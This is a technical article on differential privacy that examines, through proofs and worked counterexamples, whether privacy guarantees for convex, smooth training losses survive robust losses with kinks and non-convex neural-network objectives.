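# Do differential-privacy guarantees for convex, smooth losses carry over to neural networks trained with non-smooth robust losses?

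## Differential privacy, loss functions and the question

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on data about people. It limits how much a computation's output, such as a published average or a trained model, can depend on any one person's record. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced it in 2006, and Apple, Google, Meta and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, 2024). Software vendors also make strong claims for it. NIST, the US standards agency, sees a lack of standards for judging such claims, and in March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

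Trained models need this kind of protection because they can reveal their training data. The South Korean company Scatter Lab tried to remove identifying details from people's private messages before training a chatbot on them, but the chatbot still reproduced some of the conversations.

The proofs for early private regression and classification methods assume that the training objective is convex (bowl-shaped) and, for some methods, also smooth (its slope never jumps). Neural networks have non-convex objectives, and some train on robust losses, which limit the influence of outlying records and often have kinks. Whether the older guarantees carry over depends on where each proof uses its assumptions.

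### What the definition requires

Exact statistics can reveal information about individuals. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000 and then, after hiring one more person, an average of $505,000. Anyone can calculate that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Adding random noise to both averages would obscure that salary, and differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough.

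A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices, with the data held fixed. A small ε means that the two output distributions are nearly the same. The slack δ should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

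Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, which can be defined in two ways. Under the first convention, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under the second, D′ is D with one record replaced, so the size stays the same. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first convention (with δ = 0) implies only a guarantee of 2ε under the second. A quoted ε is hard to interpret without knowing which convention applies.

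The usual way to meet the definition starts from sensitivity, the largest distance Δ that a change of one record can move the quantity f(D). The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise in each coordinate, with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε.

This formula is valid for ε up to 1; Balle and Wang worked out an exact condition in 2018 that also covers larger values.

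If 10,000 people have ages between 0 and 100, replacing one person changes the sum of their ages by at most 100 and the average by at most 0.01, so Δ = 0.01. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 0.106 years, and the published average is within about 0.21 years of the truth 95% of the time. Changing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely, plus the one-in-a-million slack. Fioretto and colleagues work the same example with noise from the Laplace distribution, which needs no δ, and get an error of only 0.06 years. The Gaussian mechanism is the worse choice for a single number. It does better with many numbers at once because its noise scales with Euclidean distance, which for d coordinates can be √d times smaller than the sum of absolute changes that governs Laplace noise. Models have many parameters, so most private training uses Gaussian noise.

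Two properties make the definition practical. The first, post-processing, means that any further calculation on the output is at least as private as the output itself, so long as it does not use the data again. The second, composition, means that privacy losses add up in a known way. Under the basic composition rule that Avella-Medina (2019) states in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, releasing one (ε₁, δ₁) result and one (ε₂, δ₂) result from the same data is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. Releasing two averages with the settings above would give a total of ε = 1 and δ = two in a million. The privacy guarantee for a training run with thousands of noisy steps relies heavily on composition.

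### Losses and their properties

The early methods all perform empirical risk minimisation. They look for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training records plus a penalty on large parameters:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖θ‖².

Here xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is its label, and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. The privacy proofs draw on five properties that a function g may have:

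- g is L-Lipschitz if |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v. Wherever g has a gradient, the gradient's norm is then at most L.
- g is β-smooth if it has a gradient everywhere and ‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.
- g is twice differentiable if it has second derivatives at every point. A smooth function can lack them, since its slope may turn a corner without jumping.
- g is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For differentiable g this means ⟨∇g(u) − ∇g(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0.
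- g is μ-strongly convex if that inner product is at least μ‖u − v‖². Such a function curves upward everywhere, and an objective J with this property has exactly one minimiser.

*Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly the same list but defines smoothness by an upper bound of β‖u − v‖² on the inner product. This agrees with the definition above only when g is convex, so the difference matters for non-convex losses.

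For regression, write r for the residual, the label minus the prediction. For classification with labels ±1, write z for the margin, the label times the prediction. The six losses that recur below are these:

- The squared loss is ½r², with derivative r.
- The absolute loss is |r|. Its derivative is 1 for positive r and −1 for negative r, and it has none at zero. Fitting a single number with it gives the median.
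- The quantile loss at level τ, between 0 and 1, is τr for r ≥ 0 and (τ − 1)r for r < 0. The derivative is τ on one side of zero and τ − 1 on the other.
- The Huber loss with threshold k is ½r² for |r| ≤ k and k|r| − ½k² beyond. Its derivative is the residual itself, cut off at k and −k.
- The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), with derivative −1 for z < 1 and 0 for z > 1.
- Tukey's loss with threshold c is (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) for |r| ≤ c and the constant c²/6 beyond. The derivative is r(1 − r²/c²)² up to the threshold and zero after it, so a far outlier has no pull whatever.

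| Loss (as a function of r or z) | Lipschitz | Smooth | Twice differentiable | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | no | yes, β = 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Absolute | yes, L = 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Quantile | yes, L = larger of τ and 1 − τ | no | no | yes | no |
| Huber | yes, L = k | yes, β = 1 | no | yes | no |
| Hinge | yes, L = 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Tukey | yes, L ≈ 0.29c | yes, β = 1 | yes | no | no |

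Some robust losses are smooth. The Huber loss is smooth, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so it is not twice differentiable there. The absolute and quantile losses are not smooth. Tukey's loss is twice differentiable but not convex, because it curves downward once |r| passes c/√5, about 0.45c.

The name "Huber" can also mislead. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2018; first appeared in 2011) uses "Huber loss" for a hinge loss with a rounded corner, quadratic for z between 1 − h and 1 + h. It too is differentiable but not twice differentiable everywhere. Its second derivative reaches 1/(2h), so its smoothness constant grows as h shrinks and the loss approaches the true hinge.

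The table describes each loss as a function of one number, but the privacy proofs require properties of the loss as a function of θ. In a linear model the prediction is θ·x, and most of the table still holds. A convex loss remains convex in θ because the residual r is a linear function of θ. The gradient becomes −ψ(r)x, where ψ is the derivative of the loss, so a bound on ψ bounds the gradient only if the features are also bounded. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, therefore require every feature vector to lie within a ball of radius R, or project it onto that ball. Avella-Medina instead multiplies the gradient by a weight that shrinks as x grows.

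Even the squared loss does not guarantee strong convexity in a linear model's parameters. One record's loss is flat in every direction at right angles to its x, and a whole dataset's loss may be nearly flat in some directions. Yu and colleagues measured the smallest curvature of linear regression on four public datasets and found values from 0.000009 to 0.0067. A privacy proof has to cover datasets whose loss has no curvature in some directions, so it normally relies on the penalty for strong convexity, which contributes exactly Λ.

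A robust loss that is convex and Lipschitz in the residual can be neither in the parameters of a neural network. The smallest example has two weights a and b in sequence, with prediction abx, and one record with x = 1 and y = 1. The absolute loss is then |1 − ab|. It is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1 but 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0, so it is not convex. Every loss in the list fails to be convex in the same way. The absolute loss is also not Lipschitz in the weights, because away from the kink its gradient has norm √(a² + b²), which grows without limit as the weights grow.

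### Two kinds of guarantee

A privacy guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unrealistic. An accuracy guarantee, which bounds how far the private output falls short of a good answer, may assume well-behaved data. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arose when they prove privacy, but they assume independent draws from one fixed distribution when they bound the error. Dwork and colleagues take the same approach to Huber regression. Their privacy proof allows arbitrary labels and any features inside the ball, while their error analysis covers only records sampled from a suitable distribution.

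A privacy guarantee does not ensure accuracy. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns zero has ε = 0 but is useless. Dwork and colleagues discuss a less trivial case, a known error bound for private linear regression that is optimal up to logarithmic factors. When there are about as many features as records, the bound guarantees no better accuracy than always returning zero, although the algorithm is just as private.

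Whether the guarantees carry over is therefore two questions, one about privacy and one about accuracy, and a method could keep its privacy guarantee but lose its accuracy guarantee. If a privacy proof uses convexity, it no longer applies without convexity, but the algorithm may still be private for another reason. Determining whether it is private requires either a new proof or a pair of neighbouring datasets on which the differential-privacy inequality fails.

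### Why resistance to outliers is not privacy

A robust loss does not provide differential privacy by itself, because a robust fit without noise has no finite ε. But robust methods do resist the influence of a few bad records, which is similar to how privacy limits the influence of any one record. Dwork and Lei wrote in 2009 that robust estimators are "an excellent starting point" for private ones.

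Suppose a deterministic method returns θ on D and something else on a neighbour D′. If S contains only θ, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy when δ is below 1. A deterministic method can therefore meet the definition for such δ only if its output never changes between neighbours. Since a chain of neighbours connects any two datasets of the same size, such a method ignores the values in its data. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe the same problem with the plain minimiser of J, where changing one training example near the decision boundary changes the classifier and makes the ratio of probabilities infinite.

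Making a robust estimate private can require a lot of noise, because the amount depends on the most that changing one person's data could change the estimate. For the median, the classic robust statistic, that change can be very large. Suppose 5,001 people in a dataset are aged 0 and 5,000 are aged 100. The median is 0, but replacing a single 0 with 100 makes it 100. The median's sensitivity is therefore 100 years, compared with 0.01 for the average, and the Gaussian mechanism on the earlier settings would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,060 years.

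Real age data are very different from this, and on most datasets the median barely moves. Avella-Medina distinguishes global sensitivity, the worst case over all datasets, from local sensitivity, the worst case over the neighbours of the dataset at hand. Robust statistics often have a small local sensitivity and a very large global one. Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity is unsafe because the amount of noise then depends on the data and can leak information about them. For example, a dataset with zero local sensitivity would get no noise, while its neighbour might get some.

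Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, describe two differences between robustness and privacy. Robustness guarantees make sense only under assumptions about the distribution of the good data, whereas privacy must hold in the worst case. Privacy also requires insensitivity to ordinary records as well as to outliers. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, robust statistics tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted records, while privacy guarantees become meaningless when more than a constant number of records change. At ε = 0.5, for example, changing 1% of 10,000 records allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e^50.

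A robust estimator can still be made private by adding noise, under some further conditions. Avella-Medina adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the estimator's largest response to a small contamination, divided by n. Up to logarithmic factors, the noise shrinks like 1/n, faster than ordinary sampling error, so it adds almost no error in large samples. But the proof still depends on smoothness and curvature. It requires a minimum sample size, a Lipschitz-type condition on the average derivative of ψ, and a positive lower limit on curvature for every dataset that the method accepts. He concedes that users may be unable to check the curvature condition.

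Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, convert robust estimators into private ones without relying on how those estimators work. In the basic version the parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the resulting algorithm may be too slow to run. They also cite a converse, that private algorithms with a very high probability of success are automatically robust, but they claim an equivalence only for "nice enough" estimation problems. An earlier paper, *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (2012), had already found that even robust estimators have difficulty when the parameter space is very large or unbounded. Theorists now use the link both to design private algorithms and to prove limits on them. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) builds private algorithms from robust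 ones and derives limits on privacy from limits on robustness, and *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) extends a lower bound on the number of records from robust regression to private regression. None of this work makes a robust loss private on its own, because privacy still requires a source of noise.

### Where the noise can enter

Yu and colleagues classify private training methods by when they add randomness. Output perturbation minimises the objective as usual and then adds noise to the minimiser, so its privacy depends on how far one record can move that minimiser. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the objective and releases the minimiser of the sum. Its privacy proof relies on the map between the random term and the released parameters, and can fail if the loss has a kink. Gradient perturbation adds noise at every training step. Its standard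 form for neural networks, DP-SGD, first scales down any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed norm, so its privacy proof does not depend on the loss.

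## Output perturbation: how far one record can move the minimiser

The noise in output perturbation must scale with the largest distance that replacing one record in any dataset can move the minimiser of J. Chaudhuri and colleagues bound this distance for linear classifiers with a convex, differentiable loss and a penalty. Their argument is short and does not use smoothness.

### The bound for a convex loss

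Datasets D and D′ each contain n records and differ by the replacement of one record. The objective J on D has minimiser θ, and the objective J′ on D′ has minimiser θ′. Each record's loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in the parameters.

1. The two objectives share n − 1 losses and the whole penalty. They differ only by g = J′ − J = (ℓ_new − ℓ_old)/n, where ℓ_old and ℓ_new are the losses on the removed and the inserted record.
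2. The Lipschitz condition enters here. Each loss has a gradient of norm at most L, so ‖∇g‖ ≤ 2L/n everywhere.
3. A differentiable objective has zero gradient at its minimiser. Hence ∇J(θ) = 0 and ∇J(θ′) = −∇g(θ′).
4. Strong convexity enters here. Convex losses cannot cancel the curvature of the penalty, so J is Λ-strongly convex and Λ‖θ − θ′‖² ≤ ⟨∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ = ⟨∇g(θ′), θ − θ′⟩.
5. The last inner product is at most (2L/n)‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by Λ‖θ − θ′‖ gives

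‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ 2L/(nΛ).

The Lipschitz condition limits the size of the gradient from any one record, and strong convexity limits how far that gradient can move the minimiser. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume features of norm at most 1 and a loss with slope at most 1, so L = 1 in their version.

Output perturbation adds to the minimiser a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity bound. By the triangle inequality, the densities under D and D′ at any possible output differ by a factor of at most exp(ε‖θ − θ′‖/Δ), which is at most e^ε because ‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ Δ. This gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy under replacement. Gaussian noise gives the (ε, δ) version.

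### Losses with kinks keep the bound

Step 3 needs a gradient, so Chaudhuri and colleagues replace the hinge loss with rounded versions of it. Output perturbation does not require this replacement. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) compare values of the objective instead of differentiating the loss.

Since θ minimises J, strong convexity means that J(θ′) exceeds J(θ) by at least (Λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². But θ′ minimises the objective for D′, which differs from J only in the losses of the two exchanged records, so J(θ′) can exceed J(θ) by at most 2L‖θ′ − θ‖/n. Combining these bounds gives a sensitivity of at most 4L/(nΛ), twice the earlier figure.

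The extra factor of two comes from using the curvature of only one objective. J′ also rises by at least (Λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² from θ′ to θ. Adding the two inequalities doubles the left side to Λ‖θ′ − θ‖², while the exchanged losses still contribute at most 2L‖θ′ − θ‖/n. The bound is again 2L/(nΛ), and this argument uses no derivatives.

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, state the same constant for losses with kinks. They replace gradients with subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch a convex graph from below. At its kink, the absolute loss has every number from −1 to 1 as a subgradient. Their proof treats g as convex, but g is a difference of two convex losses and need not be convex. The two-sided comparison of objective values gives their bound without that assumption.

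Linear models fitted with the absolute, quantile, Huber or hinge loss therefore all keep the guarantee, provided the features lie in a ball of known radius R. The Lipschitz constant in the parameters is then R times the constant L listed for each loss in the previous section. The robust regression losses need no limit on the labels, and in this respect they are easier to make private than the squared loss. The slope of the squared loss grows with the residual, so Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues have to restrict features, labels and parameters to give it a Lipschitz constant.

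In the previous section, replacing one record moved the median from 0 to 100. If we add a penalty with Λ = 0.01 to the average absolute loss, the same replacement moves the minimiser only from 0 to about 0.01. The penalty removes the instability by pulling the estimate towards zero, but 0.01 years is a poor summary of a dataset in which most people are 100.

The bound is tight for the absolute loss. Suppose 10,000 records all have the single feature x = 1, half with label −200 and half with label 200. With Λ = 0.01, the minimiser is 0. Changing one label from −200 to 200 moves the minimiser to 0.02, which is exactly 2L/(nΛ).

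### How much noise that means

For n = 10,000, Λ = 0.01 and L = 1, the sensitivity Δ is 0.02. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian mechanism adds noise with standard deviation σ ≈ 0.21 to every parameter. With d parameters, the length of the whole noise vector is about σ√d. The noise that achieves δ = 0 grows faster with d, with an average length of dΔ/ε.

| Parameters d | Average noise length, δ = 0 | Typical length of Gaussian noise |
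|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 212 |

The minimiser's norm is at most L/Λ = 100, because at that norm the penalty's gradient is already as large as the gradient of the losses can be. Beyond roughly 220,000 parameters, the norm of the Gaussian noise typically exceeds this limit. That norm overstates the damage to a linear model's predictions, because the error in θ·x depends only on the noise along x, which has standard deviation 0.21 for any x of norm 1, however many parameters there are. For neural networks, there is no general guarantee that the prediction error stays independent of the number of parameters.

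A larger Λ reduces the noise but increases the pull towards zero, so its value has to balance the two. Trying several values on the training data and keeping the best would leak information through the choice. Chaudhuri and colleagues train the candidates on disjoint parts of the data and select among them with a randomised, private procedure. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues also try setting Λ from theory, without looking at the data. When they used this version to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin from medical records, the models were still accurate at ε = 0.1.

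### What a solver actually returns

The bound is about the exact minimiser, and software returns an approximation. If the returned point has an objective value within α of the minimum, strong convexity puts it within √(2α/Λ) of the minimiser. The error can point in opposite directions on D and D′, so the sensitivity of the returned point is at most

Δ + 2√(2α/Λ).

Lowy and Razaviyayn scale their noise to this larger quantity, which lets them use any solver. The correction can be large even when the tolerance is small. With Λ = 0.01, a tolerance of α = 0.0001 raises the sensitivity from 0.02 to about 0.30. Keeping the increase below a tenth of Δ requires α below about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

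Their algorithm requires a randomised solver to reach the tolerance only on average. That is too weak for the sensitivity argument, because a single run can still miss the tolerance by any amount. A cautious user would require the solver to reach the tolerance on every run, or add the probability of missing it to δ.

A kink in the loss makes it harder to check that the returned point is close to the minimiser. With a differentiable loss, the user can compute the gradient of J at that point, and if its norm is at most γ, the minimiser is within γ/Λ. With the absolute loss, the gradient can stay large arbitrarily close to the minimiser and then flip sign on the other side, so the user needs another certificate, such as a lower bound on the minimum from the dual problem.

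### Adding noise to the output of SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters using one record at a time. People often stop it long before it reaches a minimiser, but its output can still be stable. For convex, smooth losses, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that replacing one record changes the expected loss on any example by at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. Privacy needs a worst-case bound on the parameters themselves, which *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) proves.

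They run SGD for k passes over the data in a random order, with a constant step size η. Compare two runs on D and D′ that use the same order. On a shared record, a gradient step cannot increase the distance between the runs, provided the loss is convex and β-smooth and η ≤ 2/β. On the replaced record, the step can add at most 2Lη. Each pass meets that record once, so the final distance is at most

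2kLη (convex and smooth).

The order in which training visits the records does not depend on the data, so it is enough to have a bound that holds for every fixed order. Averaging gradients over batches of b records divides the bound by b. If the objective is also strongly convex, decreasing step sizes give a bound of 2L/(nΛ) for any number of passes. This has the same form as the bound for the exact minimiser, but L must now be a Lipschitz constant for the loss and penalty together. The method is called "bolt-on" because the noise is added after training finishes, so the training code needs no changes.

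Smoothness matters in this argument, because at a kink a step on a shared record can push the two runs apart. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far. Convexity still ensures that the subgradients at the two current points do not actively drive the runs apart, which leaves only the squared length of the difference between the two steps. The squared distance can therefore grow by up to 4L²η² per step, even on shared records, and over T steps this adds up to a distance of 2Lη√T. For k passes in a fixed order, so that T = kn, the full bound is

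2Lη√(kn) + 4kLη (convex, with kinks),

or the diameter of the permitted parameter region, if that is smaller. For full-batch gradient descent and for SGD that samples records with replacement, their bound is 4L(η√T + ηT/n), which has the same two parts.

With n = 10,000 and L = 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Passes k | Step size η | Smooth loss | Loss with kinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.04 |
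| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The step size 0.01 is 1/√n, a standard choice for one pass. With it, the smooth bound shrinks as the dataset grows, while the non-smooth bound stays near 2 for every n. Taking much smaller steps over about n passes brings the non-smooth bound back down, but requires far more computation. A better proof could not remove the η√T growth in general, because Bassily and colleagues construct convex Lipschitz losses on which it occurs once the number of parameters reaches the smaller of T and 1/η². Their examples use the maximum of many linear functions, so a linear model with the absolute loss, which has a single kink per record, may behave better than the bound suggests.

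Wu, Li and colleagues avoid the problem for the hinge loss by rounding its corner. If the corner is rounded between 1 − h and 1 + h and the features have norm at most 1, then β = 1/(2h), so the condition η ≤ 2/β becomes η ≤ 4h. For a step size of 0.01, slight rounding with h = 0.0025 is enough to recover the sensitivity of 0.02 after one pass.

So the same absolute-loss regression can have a sensitivity of 0.02 at its exact minimiser and a proven bound a hundred times larger after one pass of SGD. The difference comes from the kink in the loss, which weakens the bound for SGD without affecting the one for the exact minimiser.

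### Without convexity

Losing convexity does far more damage, and a single parameter w is enough to show it. Take an odd number n of records, where record i has the loss (w² − 1)² + sᵢw and sᵢ is 1 or −1. If the signs sum to 1, the average objective is

(w² − 1)² + w/n.

Replacing one record with s = 1 by one with s = −1 turns this into (w² − 1)² − w/n. The first term has equal minima at −1 and 1, so the sign of the tiny linear term determines which is lower. For every n, the minimiser jumps from just below −1 to just above 1, a distance of more than 2.

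The Lipschitz part of the earlier derivation still holds. The two objectives differ by 2w/n, whose slope has size 2/n, as in step 2 with L = 1. Step 4 fails because the objective curves downward between the valleys, so a small change in slope no longer implies a small move of the minimiser.

No noise scale that shrinks with n can cover this jump. As the noise shrinks, the probability of a positive output approaches 0 on one dataset and 1 on its neighbour. Suppose someone applied the convex recipe with n = 10,001 and σ = 0.21, expecting ε = 0.5. A positive output would have a probability of about 1.2 in a million on the first dataset and nearly 1 on the second. At δ = one in a million, ε must therefore be at least 13.6. Noise scaled to the true jump would make the release private, but its standard deviation would be about 21, which makes the release useless because the true answer is always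 close to 1 or −1.

Real solvers don't find the global minimiser of a neural network, but changing one record can still change where they end up. Gradient descent with small steps ends near 1 on both datasets when started at w = 0.5, but when started at 0 it goes left on one and right on the other. A random start doesn't remove the problem, because the two runs disagree whenever the start lies between approximately −1/(4n) and 1/(4n). For an ordinary starting distribution, this happens with probability of order 1/n, which is too large for δ to cover because δ should be far smaller than 1/n.

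The known stability result for SGD on non-convex losses, in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), has the same difficulty. It drops convexity but keeps smoothness, and its proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it samples the replaced record. The chance of sampling it within the first t₀ steps can be as high as t₀/n. The paper bounds an expected difference in loss, which can stay small despite an event of that probability, but a worst-case privacy guarantee must also hold when SGD samples the record early.

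A penalty makes the derivation work only if it adds more curvature than the loss subtracts where it is most concave. Tukey's loss has a second derivative of at least −0.8, so with features of norm at most 1 and Λ > 0.8, the objective is strongly convex and the sensitivity is at most 2L/(n(Λ − 0.8)). That is a heavy penalty, though, and in the two-valley example Λ would have to exceed 4, which would merge the valleys into one near 0.

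In a network, the usual weak penalty can fail to reduce the jump at all. One example is a single ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones. Its prediction is v·max(0, wx), with two weights v and w. Every label is 1, and x is 1 for (n + 1)/2 of the records and −1 for the rest. The unit can fit only one of the groups, because wx is positive for only one of them. With the absolute loss and Λ = 0.01, the minimiser fits the larger group, with w = v = 1. Replacing one record with x = 1 by one with x = −1 makes the other group the larger. The minimiser is then w = −1, v = 1, again a distance of 2 away for every odd n, and the network's predictions for the two groups have swapped.

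The penalty is the same at w = 1 and w = −1, so it doesn't affect which one is the minimiser. Raising Λ above roughly one half removes the jump, but only by driving both weights to zero, so the network predicts 0 for every input. With one more layer, no fixed Λ is large enough to make the objective convex everywhere. For three weights in sequence and the loss |1 − abc|, the downward curvature in a and b is as large as |c|, which has no upper limit.

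## Objective perturbation: why a kink in the loss can break privacy

Objective perturbation draws a random vector b before the optimisation, adds the linear term b·θ/n to the objective J, and releases the exact minimiser of the sum. Chaudhuri and colleagues developed it alongside output perturbation and found that it was generally more accurate in their experiments. One reason is that the linear term moves the minimiser by roughly ‖b‖/n divided by the curvature of the objective, so curvature from the data reduces the effect of the noise. In output perturbation, the noise must be scaled for the worst case, in which all the curvature comes from the penalty Λ. If the penalty contributes 0.01 in some direction and the data contribute another 0.1, the same b moves the minimiser one eleventh as far as it would with the penalty alone.

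The privacy proof needs a smoother loss, though, because it uses the loss's second derivative. A kink that is harmless under output perturbation can cause objective perturbation to reveal one person's data exactly.

### From the released parameters back to the noise

Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with labels ±1 and features of norm at most 1. The loss is a convex function ℓ of the margin z, with slope between −1 and 1 and second derivative at most c. The noise vector b has density ν(b) proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), where ε′ is the part of ε set aside for the noise. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if replacing one record in D gives D′. To prove privacy, they compare the probability density of the same output θ under D and under D′.

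1. At the minimiser, the gradient of the perturbed objective is zero. Hence b = −n∇J(θ), or written out,

   b = −nΛθ − Σᵢ yᵢ ℓ′(zᵢ) xᵢ, where zᵢ = yᵢ θ·xᵢ.

Anyone who knew the dataset could therefore calculate the noise from the released parameters. This step requires a differentiable loss and exact minimisation, because the gradient is zero only at the minimiser. Strong convexity makes the match one-to-one, so each b has a single minimiser θ and each θ is the minimiser for a single b.

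2. The density of the output is the density of the matching noise, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the map between them stretches or squeezes volumes:

   p(θ) = ν(b) · det A, where A = nΛI + Σᵢ ℓ″(zᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The matrix A is n times the Hessian (second derivative) of J, or n times the curvature when there is only one parameter. Outputs are denser where the objective curves sharply, because a wide range of noise values then leads to almost the same minimiser. This step requires the loss to have a second derivative.

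3. Dividing the density under D by the density under D′ gives two ratios, ν(b)/ν(b′) for the noise and det A/det A′ for the volumes.

4. The vectors b and b′ differ only by the gradients of the two exchanged records, so ‖b − b′‖ ≤ 2 and the noise ratio is at most e^ε′. This is the Lipschitz condition at work, as in output perturbation.

5. The matrices A and A′ differ only by the second-derivative terms of the exchanged records. Each term is a multiple of xxᵀ, a matrix of rank one, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is at most c. Convexity ensures that no record subtracts curvature, so every eigenvalue of A is at least nΛ. Together these facts limit the determinant ratio to (1 + c/(nΛ))².

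The released parameters are therefore (ε, 0)-differentially private with

ε = ε′ + 2 ln(1 + c/(nΛ)).

Convexity guarantees in step 1 that a point with zero gradient is the minimiser, and it keeps the determinants away from zero in step 5. On a non-convex objective, some outputs may be possible on D but impossible on D′, a problem covered in the next section.

The rank-one condition matters most in large models. It holds for a generalised linear model because a record's loss depends on θ only through θ·x. If one record could add curvature in all d directions, the determinant ratio could reach (1 + c/(nΛ))^d. For the logistic loss (c = 1/4) with n = 10,000 and Λ = 0.01, the determinant ratio uses about 0.005 of ε in a generalised linear model. Without the rank-one condition, the bound on this amount would be about 25 for a model with 10,000 parameters.

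Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, halve the bound on the logarithm of the determinant ratio. They compare both A and A′ with the matrix that contains only the penalty and the n − 1 shared records. Adding either of the exchanged records multiplies the determinant by a factor between 1 and 1 + c/(nΛ), so the ratio of the determinants of A and A′ is at most 1 + c/(nΛ), rather than the square of that factor.

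### The hinge-loss counterexample

Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013), in *Privacy constraints in regularized convex optimization*, show with a tiny example what happens when the loss has a kink. The model has one parameter f, and each dataset has one record. In D the record is x = 1 with label 1, and in D′ it is x = −1 with label 1. With the hinge loss, the perturbed objectives are

- on D: max(0, 1 − f) + (Λ/2)f² + bf,
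- on D′: max(0, 1 + f) + (Λ/2)f² + bf.

On D, the hinge has its kink at f = 1, where its slope changes from −1 to 0. This point minimises the whole objective if the objective slopes down or is flat just to the left and slopes up or is flat just to the right. That requires −1 + Λ + b ≤ 0 and Λ + b ≥ 0, so every b between −Λ and 1 − Λ gives the output 1.

On D′, the objective has no kink near f = 1. Its slope at f = 1 is 1 + Λ + b, which is zero only when b = −(1 + Λ).

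Noise with a continuous distribution falls in the interval with some positive probability p, but hits any single value with probability zero. For the set S = {1}, the definition of differential privacy then requires

p ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

With δ = 0, no finite ε satisfies this inequality. Chaudhuri and Sarwate draw only that conclusion, but the inequality also fails for any δ smaller than p, however large ε is. For Λ = 0.01 and ε′ = 1, the noise density is ¼exp(−|b|/2) and p is about 0.20, so δ would have to be at least about 0.20, which is too large to give useful protection.

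The same failure can occur with 10,000 records, all with label 1, and Λ = 0.01. Suppose one record has x = 1, another 200 have x = 0.5, and the remaining 9,799 have x = 0, so they do not affect the fit. At f = 1, the 200 records contribute a total slope of −100, which exactly cancels the penalty's slope, nΛf = 100. The loss on the record with x = 1 has its kink at f = 1, so every b from 0 to 1 gives the output 1, and p is again about 0.20. If that record is replaced with one that has x = −1, only b = −1 gives the output 1. More data do not reduce the leak, because the width of the interval equals the jump in one record's slope.

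Gaussian noise does not solve the problem either. In 2012, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta's *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* introduced a Gaussian version of objective perturbation for datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. For smooth losses with L = 1, its formula gives a standard deviation of about 11 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If this noise were used with the hinge loss on the 10,000 records above, despite the smoothness condition, the output would be 1 with probability about 0.036. Removing the kinked record would reduce that probability to zero, so the true δ would be at least 36,000 times the intended one. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ would require a standard deviation of about 400,000. The slopes of all 10,000 losses add up to at most 10,000, so the noise would determine the output.

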